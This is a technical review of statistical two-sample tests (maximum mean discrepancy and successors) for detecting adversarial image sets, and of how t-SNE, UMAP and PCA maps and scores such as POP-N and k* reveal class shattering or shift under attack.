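The null hypothesis is that both sets come from the same distribution. The tester chooses a statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the distributions differ, and computes it for the actual division into clean and suspect images. The tester then pools all the images, shuffles them, deals them into two new sets of the original sizes and computes the statistic again. If the null hypothesis is true, the actual division is as arbitrary as any shuffled one, so its statistic should not stand out. After R shuffles, the p-value, as given by Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, is

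$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : T_r \ge T\}}{R+1}$$

where T is the statistic for the actual division and T_r the statistic for shuffle r. If two of 99 shuffles give a value at least as large as T, p is 3/100. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if p is no larger than a chosen level α, usually 0.05.

The false-alarm rate is the probability of rejecting when the distributions are the same. Shuffling keeps it at or below α for any statistic if the images are independent draws. Shuffling does not guarantee the test's power, which is the probability of rejecting when the distributions differ. Power depends on the statistic, the number of images and the size of the difference.

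A failure to reject does not show that two distributions are equal. Zhou and colleagues ran one established test on sets of 50 CIFAR-10 images, each including 10 adversarial images. The test rejected equality in 5.2% of runs, hardly more than the 4.0% for entirely clean sets, so it missed the contamination about 95% of the time.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Most of this work uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) as the statistic. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a score for how similar two points are. The Gaussian kernel is

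$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-y\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width σ. The squared MMD between distributions P and Q is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, and y and y′ are independent draws from Q. This is the average similarity within each distribution minus twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are equal, the three averages are equal and MMD is zero. For some kernels, called characteristic, MMD is zero only if the distributions are equal. The Gaussian kernel is one of these, so with unlimited data it would reveal any difference. In practice, the tester averages over pairs from the two samples and leaves out the pairing of an image with itself.

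Suppose each image is a single number, the clean set is {0, 1}, the perturbed set is {2, 3} and σ = 1. Points at distances 1, 2 and 3 have similarities of 0.607, 0.135 and 0.011. The one pair within each set has a similarity of 0.607. The four pairs between the sets are at distances 2, 3, 1 and 2, and their average similarity is 0.222. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77.

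Four numbers can be divided into a first and a second pair in six ways. The actual division and its mirror image both give 0.77. The two divisions that put 0 with 2 give −0.64, and the two that put 0 with 3 give −0.12. An estimate can be negative, although the true value cannot. Two of the six divisions are at least as extreme as the actual one, so p is 2/6, or 0.33. The test cannot reject equality here even though the sets do not overlap. With four numbers in each set there are 70 divisions, and p can fall to 2/70, or 0.03.

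The width σ also matters. With σ = 0.1, every pair of different numbers in the example has a similarity close to 0, so all divisions give nearly the same MMD². With σ = 100, all similarities are close to 1, and MMD² measures little except the difference between the two means.

A wide kernel also makes MMD less sensitive to small perturbations. If an attack moves images by an average Euclidean distance d, MMD is at most d/σ, where σ is the kernel width. MMD can therefore be close to zero even when a suitable detector would identify every perturbed image. In this respect, it resembles transport distance more than total variation.

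### Detection with 50 images and failure with 10,000

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, ran the MMD test with a Gaussian kernel on the raw inputs of several classifiers. Their data were MNIST digits, Android apps labelled malicious or benign, and microRNA measurements from the blood serum of breast cancer patients and controls. Besides FGSM, they used the Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA), which changes a few influential features one at a time, and attacks designed for support vector machines (SVMs) and decision trees. They counted an attack as confidently detected only if the test rejected equality of the two distributions at the 0.05 level in all 200 repetitions, each on a new random sample. The table gives the smallest number of adversarial inputs needed to meet this standard.

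| Data | FGSM | JSMA | SVM attack | Decision-tree attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 50 | 100 | 10 | not detected with 500 |
| Android apps | 50 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
| Serum samples | 50 | 10 | no result | 50 |

On clean data the test accepted equality about 95% of the time, as it should.

Some of these attacks were easier to detect than the results suggest. The FGSM bound on MNIST was 0.275, nearly nine times the 8/255 common in later tests on CIFAR-10. The Android app features are all 0 or 1, but FGSM and the SVM attack give them other values, which Grosse and colleagues acknowledge are straightforward to detect. The decision-tree attack on MNIST, which escaped detection, changes one pixel on average. The MMD between its images and clean training digits was 0.100, compared with 0.105 for unmodified test digits. Mirroring the digits gave 0.306, slightly more than FGSM with ε = 0.07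 (0.281), so a large MMD indicates a difference but not necessarily an attack.

Grosse and colleagues also argue that the clean and adversarial distributions must differ, because otherwise the classifier would label adversarial examples correctly. This argument holds for the distribution of each class under the original labels, but their main test compares marginals, which ignore class. If two Gaussian classes change places, accuracy can collapse while the marginal stays the same.

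They also ran the test within each class, which removes the variation between classes and often requires fewer inputs. The number fell from 100 to 50 for JSMA on MNIST and from 50 to 10 for FGSM on the Android apps. They grouped adversarial inputs by original label in one version and by predicted label in another, but their text contradicts their table on which grouping makes detection easier.

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, reran the MMD test on adversarial examples from their own attack. With sets of 100 images, the test did not reject the hypothesis that the clean and adversarial images came from the same distribution. On CIFAR-10, it did not reject this hypothesis even with all 10,000 test images. They concluded that statistical tests could not detect adversarial examples without significant modification.

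The two papers tested perturbations of very different sizes, so their results are compatible. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had a mean Euclidean length of 2.05 on an undefended MNIST network, while changing all 784 pixels by 0.275 gives a length of 7.7. Carlini and Wagner's mean length was 0.169 on CIFAR-10, which Grosse and colleagues did not use.

The bound on MMD means the test had at most a small difference to detect. Unrelated CIFAR-10 images typically lie more than 10 apart in Euclidean distance. With a kernel width of 10, perturbations of length 0.169 can produce an MMD of at most 0.0169, or an MMD² of about 0.0003. The estimate of MMD² varies by chance on the order of 1/n, which is 0.01 for 100 images and 0.0001 for 10,000. The true MMD² is probably well below its upper limit, because changes to different images partly cancel out, so even 10,000 images may be too few to detect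 the difference with this kernel.

Using the whole test set may have caused a second problem. If the clean comparison set came from the same images, it contained the originals of many perturbed images. Matched sets look more alike than independent ones, so shuffled splits tend to give larger values than the actual split, and the test almost never rejects. Grosse and colleagues sampled from 60,000 images when they measured MMD on MNIST, so such pairs were rare.

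MNIST has another peculiarity that helps detection. Carlini and Wagner found that pixels near the border of a natural digit are almost always exactly 0, whereas typical adversarial digits have non-zero values there. They used principal component analysis to look for a corresponding difference on CIFAR-10 and found none.

### A kernel built on classifier features

Gao and colleagues reproduced the failure on CIFAR-10 with six attacks and attributed it to three causes. The Gaussian kernel is a poor measure of similarity between photographs, earlier authors had not tuned its width, and adversarial images may not be independent of one another. Their replacement kernel is

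$$k(x,y) = \left[(1-\beta)\,s(x,y) + \beta\right] q(x,y)$$

Here s is a Gaussian kernel on the penultimate-layer features of a classifier trained on clean images, q is a Gaussian kernel on the images themselves, and β is a number between 0 and 1. In most of the paper's experiments, the classifier that supplies the features is also the one under attack. When β is small, two images count as similar only if both their features and their pixels are similar. The pixel kernel and β are included to make the combined kernel characteristic. A kernel on features alone could give an MMD of zero for two different distributions, because features discard information.

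They then tune β and the two widths to maximise power. For large sets, power depends mainly on √n × MMD² divided by σ_H, the variability of the estimate when the distributions differ. They therefore maximise the ratio

$$J = \frac{\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma_H}$$

Maximising MMD² alone could favour a kernel whose estimates are too noisy to be useful. Tuning also requires separate data, because a kernel fitted to the same two sets it is used to compare would exaggerate the difference between them. Gao and colleagues fitted their kernel on 500 clean and 500 adversarial images and tested it on others, so a test on 500 suspect images requires about 1,000 suspect images in total.

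Shuffling assumes independent images, and an attacker who makes four versions of one photograph violates that assumption. Gao and colleagues used the wild bootstrap instead, which multiplies the terms of the statistic by random weights. Each weight depends partly on the one before it:

$$W_t = e^{-1/l}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/l}}\;\xi_t$$

where the ξ values are independent standard normal numbers and l controls how far the dependence extends. In comparisons within the same dependent adversarial set, a tuned Gaussian test gave too many false alarms, and adding the wild bootstrap brought the rate back to normal. But the value they chose, l = 0.2, gives neighbouring weights a correlation of only e⁻⁵, or 0.007. It is therefore unclear how much the procedure corrects for dependence. Their direct measure of dependence was at most 14% higher for adversarial images than for natural ones.

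On CIFAR-10, with sets of 500 images and ε = 0.0314 (8/255), the new test had the highest power of all the tests compared. This held for FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner, AutoAttack (a standard combination of attacks) and Square (which needs only the classifier's output scores). The new test also performed best on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits.

Gao and colleagues also tried MMD with features that other researchers use to detect individual adversarial images. One version used local intrinsic dimension, which describes how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. The other used Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from a class centre relative to the spread of the features. Both versions had false-alarm rates far above 5% on clean data, so a rejection by either is weak evidence that the perturbed images follow a different distribution.

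The features' sensitivity to any perturbation, which they blame, cannot fully explain the false alarms. If the shuffling is done correctly, the false-alarm rate stays at or below 5% however sensitive the features are, as long as the tester computes them in the same way for every image. Either the procedure treated the two clean sets differently or the resampling was invalid.

### What a rejection establishes

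A successful attack has to change the features of the network it fools, but a valid rejection by a test on those features shows more than that the attack worked, because the test compares whole sets without labels. If two equally common classes exchanged features, as the two Gaussian classes exchanged places, the network would misclassify every image, but no such test could detect the attack. A valid rejection shows that clean and perturbed images have different marginal distributions in feature space, and therefore in pixel space.

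The difference may still reflect the attack more than the images. PGD keeps raising the loss after the predicted label has changed, so it can push features well beyond the region where natural images of the predicted class lie. An attack can also change how many images the network assigns to each class. Either effect could make a test reject the null hypothesis, but neither shows that the images look unnatural to a person.

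Image selection may also contribute to the difference between the sets. Gao and colleagues kept only adversarial images whose originals the network had classified correctly, while the clean sets apparently came from the whole test set. The clean sets would then include images that the network misclassifies, which are likely to have unusual features, so the two sets could differ slightly even without perturbation.

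Gao and colleagues attacked ResNet-18 and ran the test on features from ResNet-34, then swapped the two networks. They report that the test still worked well, both on sets of 10 to 100 images and when they mixed in clean images. They say this is because perturbations tend to fool several networks. The shift in features therefore isn't confined to the attacked network, but the second network was trained on the same images and may have been fooled too.

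Their pixel-based tests provide evidence that doesn't rely on a classifier's features. One used a Gaussian kernel with a tuned width, and another used a kernel that a neural network learned from the pixels of the two sets. Both detected FGSM and Square much more often than the untuned Gaussian test.

Gao and colleagues also present t-SNE maps of the penultimate-layer features of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, coloured by the original class of each CIFAR-10 test image. The clean images show clear class structure. Gao and colleagues say that the adversarial images have lost this semantic information, although the photographs still show the same objects. The maps show the joint distribution of features and original labels, which had to change once the attack succeeded. The maps cannot explain why the test rejects, because the test does not use the labels.

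Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, give a theoretical reason to expect the marginal to change. They assume that every image has one true label and that the attack never alters it. The set B of images that the classifier gets wrong is then fixed, and the error rate is the probability of B. A drop in accuracy therefore changes the marginal as well as the joint distribution, and total variation between the clean and perturbed marginals is at least as large as the drop. (Zhang and colleagues state a looser bound, with twice the total variation.)

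This argument does not apply to the Gaussian example because the classes overlap, so a point has no single true label. The assumption is much more plausible for photographs and small perturbation bounds, so there the argument is a strong one that successful attacks change the marginal. But recognising B requires the true labels, which are not available to a two-sample test on unlabelled images, so the test can miss even a large difference.

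Zhang and colleagues infer that an attacker who makes adversarial images harder to distinguish from clean ones must also cause fewer errors. This is true if total variation becomes small enough, but it may not be true for MMD, which they use in practice, because MMD can be small while total variation is large.

### Small sets and attacks that adapt to the test

Zhou and colleagues measured power on much smaller sets. They attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with PGD at ε = 4/255 and used the attacked network's features. The table gives the share of runs in which each test rejected equality of the two distributions. In the last column, the attacker also tried to minimise the test statistic.

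| Test | 10 images | 20 images | 50 images | 10 images, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.83 | – |
| MMD-DUAL, which combines several kernels | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | – |
| Variance discrepancy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| USAD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

Variance discrepancy compares how widely the features are spread in the two sets. With a Gaussian kernel, the spread of a set is 1 minus the average similarity between two different images in it. USAD combines this with a comparison of how much each image's features vary under added random noise.

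With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is above zero for any two distributions with different spreads, so in principle it can detect such differences. Zhou and colleagues, however, argue that it is insensitive to them. Variance discrepancy has the advantage of detecting them with fewer images.

They also report that adversarial sets had markedly higher variance than clean ones in the attacked network's features. This is consistent with cluster shattering, but the variance would also rise if clusters stayed compact and moved farther apart. The measure does not use labels, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

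The adaptive attack avoids much of the extra spread. With sets of 50, variance discrepancy detected it in 61% of runs, compared with 100% for ordinary PGD. USAD detected it in every run with 30 or more images. Gao and colleagues had earlier attacked the classifier and a fixed version of their statistic together. Their test still detected the resulting images, and only 61% of them fooled the classifier, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack. These results suggest that trying to evade a test makes it harder to fool the classifier, but they don't rule out an attack that does both. Feng Liu is an author of the 2021, 2025 and 2026 papers, so the later results don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

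Zhou and colleagues also caution that an attack may not be the cause of a rejection, since a harmless change in the data can alter the same quantities.

### From sets to single images

A set can differ clearly from clean data even if no image in it looks unusual. Suppose a measurement has a standard deviation of 1 in both clean and perturbed images, and the attack raises its mean by 0.5. The average over 50 perturbed images then lies 3.5 standard errors above the clean mean, which is strong evidence of a difference. But the two distributions overlap heavily, so if the measurement is normally distributed and half the images are perturbed, the best cut-off classifies only 60% of individual images correctly.

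Grosse and colleagues compare the set test to an intrusion alarm because it detects an attack but doesn't identify the inputs responsible. When they tried the kernel test with a single suspect input, it was unreliable on high-dimensional data. Zhou and colleagues show how to split their statistic into a contribution from each image, so that images can be ranked by how suspicious they are, but the limit on false alarms applies only to the whole set, not to individual images. Discarding a set that fails the test would also discard its clean images, so Zhang and colleagues pass suspect sets through a denoiser instead.

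Carlini and Wagner also examined a detector for single images. It compares an image's final hidden-layer features with those of training images from the predicted class, and gives a higher score when the features lie in a dense region. The detector worked on MNIST when the attacker did not know about it. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images scored higher than the photographs they were made from. Most of these adversarial images were therefore more typical of their predicted class than the originals were of theirs, as measured in the attacked network's features.

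## How two-dimensional maps are computed and scored

A two-sample test on unlabelled images cannot show whether perturbed cat images have spread out or moved in among the dog images. A two-dimensional map can help because it gives each image a position, which the reader can colour by class. The three usual methods are PCA, t-SNE and UMAP. Each takes n points x₁, …, xₙ, which are lists of numbers such as 3,072 pixel values or 512 features, and returns two coordinates yᵢ for each point. In their standard form, all three place the points without using the labels, which only determine the colours.

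### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the points onto the plane in which they vary most. It subtracts the mean x̄ from every point and computes the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top$$

The eigenvector of Σ with the largest eigenvalue points in the direction of greatest variance, and the eigenvalue is the variance in that direction. The eigenvector with the next-largest eigenvalue gives the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it. With these two vectors as the columns of a matrix W, the map position is

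$$y_i = W^\top (x_i-\bar{x})$$

Variance is half the average squared distance between two random points, so PCA gives the most weight to preserving large distances. The projection can shorten a distance but never lengthen it. Points far apart on the map are therefore far apart in the data, but points close together on the map may not be close in the data.

In the Gaussian example with 3,072 coordinates, the direction that separates the classes has a variance of 8.68, of which 7.68 comes from the gap between the class means and 1 from noise. Every other direction has a variance of 1. Given enough points, PCA makes the separating direction its first axis, and the map shows two clear clusters even though it keeps only 0.3% of the total variance. After the attack that swaps the classes, PCA produces the same map with the colours swapped.

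### t-SNE

The name t-SNE stands for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding. It tries to keep near neighbours together and is much less concerned with large distances. Van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*, start by turning distances into probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

This is the probability of drawing point j as a neighbour of point i, if the chance of drawing a point falls with distance along a Gaussian curve of width σᵢ. The user does not set the widths directly but chooses a perplexity, and the algorithm adjusts each σᵢ until

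$$2^{H_i} = \text{perplexity}, \qquad H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

Perplexity is roughly the effective number of neighbours each point has. If 30 points are equally likely neighbours and all others have probability zero, the perplexity is exactly 30. Typical values are between 5 and 50. Kernel widths are smaller in dense regions and larger in sparse ones, so even a perturbed image far from everything else has about as many effective neighbours as an image in the middle of a cluster.

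The algorithm then averages the two directions, because j may be a likely neighbour of i when i is not a likely neighbour of j:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n}$$

On the map, t-SNE uses a different curve to turn distances into similarities:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}, \qquad q_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l} w_{kl}}$$

The change of curve deals with what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Doubling the radius of a ball in ten dimensions multiplies its volume by 1,024, but doubling the radius of a disc on a page multiplies its area by only 4. The page therefore has far too little room for all the points at moderate distances. If the map also used a Gaussian curve, many small attractions between these points would pull the clusters together in the middle. The curve 1/(1 + d²) has a much heavier tail. Before normalisation, it falls to 0.01 only at a distance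 of 9.9, while the Gaussian similarity exp(−d²) reaches 0.01 at 2.1. This lets moderately dissimilar points sit far apart on the map, which opens gaps between clusters.

The positions come from minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of similarities:

$$C = \sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

This cost function penalises placing true neighbours too far apart much more than placing dissimilar points too close together. A pair of true neighbours with p = 0.01 that is too far apart in the map, at q = 0.001, adds 0.023 to the cost. A pair with p = 0.001 that is too close, at q = 0.01, subtracts 0.0023. The second error is penalised only indirectly, because the q values must add up to 1 and a higher q for this pair leaves less for the others.

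The minimisation starts from random positions bunched tightly around the centre and moves the points step by step along the gradient

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial y_i} = 4\sum_j (p_{ij}-q_{ij})(y_i-y_j)(1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2)^{-1}$$

The points on the map move as if joined by springs. Two points attract each other if they are more similar in the data than on the map, and repel each other if they are less similar. Van der Maaten and Hinton ran 1,000 steps and multiplied all the p values by 4 for the first 50. This "early exaggeration" makes clusters tight at the start, which leaves empty space for them to move past one another. Different starting positions can still lead to different final maps.

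### UMAP

UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) also concentrates on near neighbours, but it starts by building a graph that links each point to its k nearest neighbours. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive it from the assumption that the data are spread evenly over a manifold. Real data rarely are, so UMAP gives each point its own scale of distance, stretched or shrunk until the points around it look evenly spread. The strength of the link from i to a neighbour j is

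$$p_{j|i} = \exp\left(-\frac{d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here ρᵢ is the distance from i to its nearest neighbour, and the algorithm chooses σᵢ so that the strengths of the k links add up to log₂ k. Points outside the k nearest get a strength of 0. If a point's three nearest neighbours lie at distances 2, 3 and 5, and σ is 2, the links have strengths 1, 0.61 and 0.22. The nearest neighbour always gets a strength of 1, however far away it is.

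The link from i to j and the link from j to i usually differ in strength, because each point has its own scale. UMAP merges them with

$$p_{ij} = p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}-p_{j|i}\,p_{i|j}$$

which is the probability that at least one of two independent links exists. Strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 combine to 0.9. On the map, the similarity of two points is

$$q_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+a\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b}}$$

where a and b control how tightly points may pack together. With a = b = 1, this is the numerator of t-SNE's q. There is no division by a sum over all pairs, so the similarity of two points depends only on their own distance. UMAP then minimises the cross-entropy, which up to a constant is

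$$C = -\sum_{i<j}\left[p_{ij}\log q_{ij} + (1-p_{ij})\log(1-q_{ij})\right]$$

The first term pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. With 10,000 points there are about 50 million pairs, but if k is 15, at most 150,000 of them are linked. Computing the repulsion for every pair would be slow, so UMAP uses negative sampling. Each time it pulls two linked points together, it also draws a few points at random and pushes them away. Nearly all randomly drawn points are non-neighbours, so this approximates the full repulsion. Negative sampling is possible because q has no normalising sum, which would make the value for each pair depend on every other pair.

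McInnes and colleagues claim that UMAP "arguably" preserves more large-scale structure than t-SNE, and *Machine Learning for Scientific Visualization* (2025) repeats the claim without the qualifier. UMAP's cost function only weakly supports this claim. All unlinked pairs have p = 0, so the cost function favours keeping them apart but does not specify how far. If a map places the dog cluster next to the cats and the truck cluster across the page, this placement may reflect the chain of links between the classes or only the points' starting positions.

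Both methods also adjust to local density. If an attack moves cat images along the data manifold and packs them more densely in one region, without changing which images are neighbours, t-SNE and UMAP will remove much of the difference in density. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves more generally that the strength of the clusters in the data cannot always be inferred from a t-SNE map.

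### Pixels or features

A two-dimensional map is computed from distances in a chosen space, and for perturbed images that choice can determine the result in advance. At ε = 3/255, a perturbed CIFAR-10 image is far closer in pixel space to its original than to unrelated images. A map of both sets computed from pixel distances will therefore tend to place each perturbed image next to its original, and the classes will look about as well separated as before. This would happen even if a detector could identify every perturbed image from a single pixel.

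A successful attack is bound to change the class structure in the attacked network's penultimate layer, so a map of another model's features is more informative. The choice of layer also matters, because features from early layers may not group images by class even before an attack.

Preprocessing can remove almost all of a perturbation. Van der Maaten and Hinton used PCA to reduce every data set to 30 dimensions before running t-SNE, partly to suppress noise. This step removes most of any perturbation that is nearly perpendicular to the 30 directions PCA keeps.

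A map of perturbed data needs to be compared with a map of the clean data, because a class can form separate groups even without perturbation. In van der Maaten and Hinton's map of 400 face photographs, some people's ten pictures form two groups, often because the head faces a different way in some of them. In one of their maps of MNIST digits, sevens written in the continental style form a small separate cluster. Two groups of perturbed sevens would be evidence of shattering only if the clean sevens did not already form the same two groups.

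### Fitting the two sets together or separately

Steinberg and Munro compare two ways of placing perturbed images on a map. Joint fitting computes positions for the clean and perturbed points together. Out-of-sample fitting fits the map to the clean points only, then uses it to place the perturbed ones.

Out-of-sample fitting makes attacks easier to compare because the clean part of the map stays fixed. Under joint fitting, each new attack produces a new map in which the clean clusters may also have moved. But a map fitted on clean points represents only the directions and neighbourhoods in the clean data. Suppose an attack adds 10 to a coordinate that is 0 in every clean image. PCA fitted on the clean images gives this coordinate no weight, so the perturbed points land where they would have landed without the change. If PCA is instead fitted on equal numbers of clean and perturbed points,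 the coordinate has a variance of 25. It becomes an axis of the map if at most one other direction has a larger variance, and the two sets then separate completely.

Standard t-SNE produces positions but no function for placing new points, so Steinberg and Munro used it only with joint fitting. UMAP can add new points, but it places them according to their nearest neighbours among the fitted ones, so a group of perturbed images unlike any clean image would still end up among clean images. Parametric UMAP trains a neural network to compute map positions from the features, and the network can then place any new image. Steinberg and Munro's scores for ordinary UMAP differ greatly between joint and out-of-sample fitting.

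### One map in two colourings

Suppose a map of the attacked network's features contains clean clusters of cats, dogs, deer and frogs, and an attack on 90 cat images sends 30 into each of the other three clusters. Colouring the points by original label shows the cats in three separate groups, each inside another class, so the class looks broken up. Colouring the same points, in the same positions, by predicted label gives the 30 images among the dogs the dogs' colour, and likewise for those among the deer and frogs. Every cluster then has a single colour, and the map looks as intact as the clean one.

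Colouring a map by predicted label can also make an intact class look broken up. In the features of a second network that the attack does not fool, the same 90 images might stay together in the cat cluster. Colouring them by original label would then show an intact class, while colouring them by the first network's predictions would show three colours mixed together. That mixture would come from the first network's errors.

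A good map therefore shows both the true label and the predicted label. *Panda or Gibbon?* (2024), an interactive introduction to adversarial attacks, colours the left half of each point by its true label and the right half by its predicted label. Steinberg and Munro draw the clean points faintly in their class colours and add the perturbed images of one original class in black. The panel shows the original label, and the colour of the surrounding clean points shows which class the perturbed images have moved into.

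### Seeds and settings

The random seed sets the starting positions in t-SNE and the random draws in UMAP, so two runs on identical data can produce different layouts. Steinberg and Munro used the default settings of their software and repeated each projection with 100 seeds. *Panda or Gibbon?* averages several t-SNE runs to get a more stable picture. Averaging moves a point nearer the middle if it lands in different places in different runs. The runs also have to be aligned first, since a rotated or mirrored t-SNE map fits the data equally well.

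Van der Maaten and Hinton, discussing an earlier version of the method, consider choosing the best of several maps much less of a problem than choosing a classifier by its test results, because the aim is to see structure in the data at hand. This is reasonable for exploration, but less so when the map is used as evidence about whether an attack broke up the classes, because the person choosing could favour one answer. Choosing the run with the lowest loss, or reporting a score over many seeds, avoids this.

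Perplexity and the number of neighbours k affect the apparent number of groups. With a perplexity of 30, most of the effective neighbours of an image in an isolated group of ten must lie outside the group, which pulls the group towards others. With a perplexity of 5, the same group can remain separate. Comparisons between clean and perturbed images should therefore use the same settings for both, and preferably test several values of each setting. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* uses simple data sets to show how such maps can mislead.

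### Neighbour agreement and the silhouette score

A number is easier to compare across attacks and seeds than a picture. Neighbour agreement is the share of each point's k nearest neighbours that have the same label as the point, averaged over all points. With k = 1, it equals the accuracy of a classifier that gives each point the label of its nearest neighbour. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested such a classifier on MNIST. It made errors on 5.75% of digits when it used the 784 pixel values and on 5.13% when it used positions on a t-SNE map. A map can thus have slightly better class structure than the data behind it, so it is worth computing the score in the original space too. (Part of the gain may come from the other digits, since this map showed 6,000 digits but used all 60,000 to compute their similarities.)

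For a perturbed set, agreement depends on whether the neighbours counted are perturbed or clean images. If only perturbed neighbours count, a class that splits into four compact groups of 20 still has near-perfect agreement at k = 5, because each image's five nearest neighbours belong to its own group. Agreement also stays perfect when two classes swap places. If only clean neighbours count, and the perturbed images keep their original labels, agreement drops to zero when two classes swap places, but it stays high for a class that splits up in empty space, as long as the nearest clean images still belong to that class.

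The silhouette score uses distances instead of ranks. As Bergam and colleagues define it, a(i) is the average distance from point i to the other members of its cluster, b(i) is the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, and

$$S(i) = \frac{b(i)-a(i)}{\max\{a(i),\,b(i)\}}$$

The score of a set is the average of its points' scores. It is close to 1 when clusters are compact and well separated, near 0 when they are barely separated, and negative when points lie closer to another cluster than to their own. Treating each class as a cluster makes the score a measure of class structure.

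A cat image with an average distance of 2 to other cats and 8 to dogs, the nearest other class, has a silhouette score of (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75. If the cats split into two equal groups 20 apart and the dogs stay at a distance of 8, the average distance to other cats rises to about 11 and the score falls to −0.27. The silhouette score therefore detects when a class breaks into a few large pieces, unlike agreement among perturbed neighbours. If the cats instead mix completely with the dogs, both averages are about 2 and the score is 0. If the cats and dogs swap places as whole clusters, the score stays at 0.75.

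Silhouette scores from different spaces are not comparable. In the Gaussian example, two points of the same class are about 78.4 apart and two points of different classes about 78.6, which gives a silhouette score of 0.002. On the PCA map of the same data, the score is about 0.7. The best classifier is right 99.7% of the time in both spaces, so a low score in a high-dimensional space does not mean the classes are inseparable.

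### POP-N

Steinberg and Munro designed a score for maps of perturbed images called POP-N, for "preserving output predictions" in N dimensions, so the score for a two-dimensional map is POP-2. For each perturbed image, they find the nearest clean image on the map, considering only clean images that the attacked network classified correctly. If that clean image's label matches the network's prediction for the perturbed image, the prediction counts as preserved. The score is the share of perturbed images whose predictions are preserved.

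For example, if the nearest clean image has the predicted class for two of three perturbed images, the score is 2/3. Steinberg and Munro use the nearest image rather than the nearest class centre because a class may form several clusters, or a single cluster that is elongated or much larger than the others.

POP-N measures how closely a map matches the attacked network's decisions, not how well the perturbed set keeps its classes. If an attack fools the network on every image, a score of 1 means that every perturbed image lies next to a clean image of a wrong class, which is complete class shift under the original labels. The 90 cats divided among dogs, deer and frogs would also score 1, so the score does not show whether a class moved together or broke up.

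A low score is harder to interpret. The map may have distorted the features, but even in the full 512-dimensional space, a perturbed image just across the decision boundary can have a nearest neighbour from its original class. Computing the same score on the unprojected features would show how much the map lowers it. Steinberg and Munro limit the score to the penultimate layer, where the features directly determine the prediction, and leave a score for earlier layers to future work.

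### The k\* distribution

*k\* Distribution* (Kotyan, Ueda and Vargas, 2023) avoids maps because they distort local neighbourhoods. In one example, t-SNE and UMAP maps of a network's output features showed tight class clusters, while a PCA map of the same features showed overlapping ones. The method ranks all other images by their distance from a given image in feature space. The given image's k\* value is the rank of the first neighbour from a different class, divided by the number of images in its own class.

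In a class of 80 images that forms one isolated cluster, the nearest 79 neighbours of every image belong to its class and the 80th does not, so k\* is 80/80 = 1. If the class breaks into four groups of 20 with other classes in between, k\* is at most 20/80 = 0.25. Kotyan and colleagues then look at how the values are distributed within a class and compute the skewness

$$\gamma = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (k^*_i-\mu)^3}{\sigma^3}$$

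where n is the number of images in the class, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of their k\* values. They distinguish three patterns:

- **Fractured** (γ above 0.5): most values are low, which they attribute to a class split into several groups with other classes between them.
- **Overlapped** (γ between −0.5 and 0.5): the values are spread almost evenly, with some images deep inside a cluster and others where classes meet.
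- **Clustered** (γ below −0.5): most values are high, and only images near the edge of the cluster have low ones.

Despite its name, the "fractured" pattern can come from class shift as well as cluster shattering. If the cats move as one group into an equally large dog cluster and mix evenly, they are all still in one place, but each successive neighbour has about an even chance of being a dog. Most k\* values are then tiny, and the skewness is about 2.1, well inside the fractured range.

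Clean classes are often fractured too. Kotyan and colleagues examined ResNet-50 on 50,000 clean ImageNet images in 1,000 classes, using the original labels. In the output layer, 935 classes were fractured, compared with 837 in the average-pooling layer just before it and all 1,000 in each of two earlier layers. The output-layer count ranged from 901 to 949 depending on the distance measure. In a smaller set with 16 broad classes, dogs were fractured even though the network classified 95% of them correctly. Fracturing in a perturbed class is therefore evidence of damage only if the same class was less fractured before the attack, in the same layer and with the same distance measure.

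The k\* distribution also does not depend on absolute distances, as Kotyan and colleagues acknowledge. The k\* values do not change if an attack moves all the clusters twice as far apart, or splits a class into pieces that remain closer to one another than to any other class.

### Which score registers which damage

The table assumes original labels for every score except POP-N, which uses predicted labels for the perturbed images.

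| Score | Cluster shattering | Class shift |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with perturbed neighbours | Only if images scatter singly or in very small groups among other classes | Only if classes mix |
| Agreement with clean neighbours | Only if the pieces land near other classes | Yes, even if whole classes change places |
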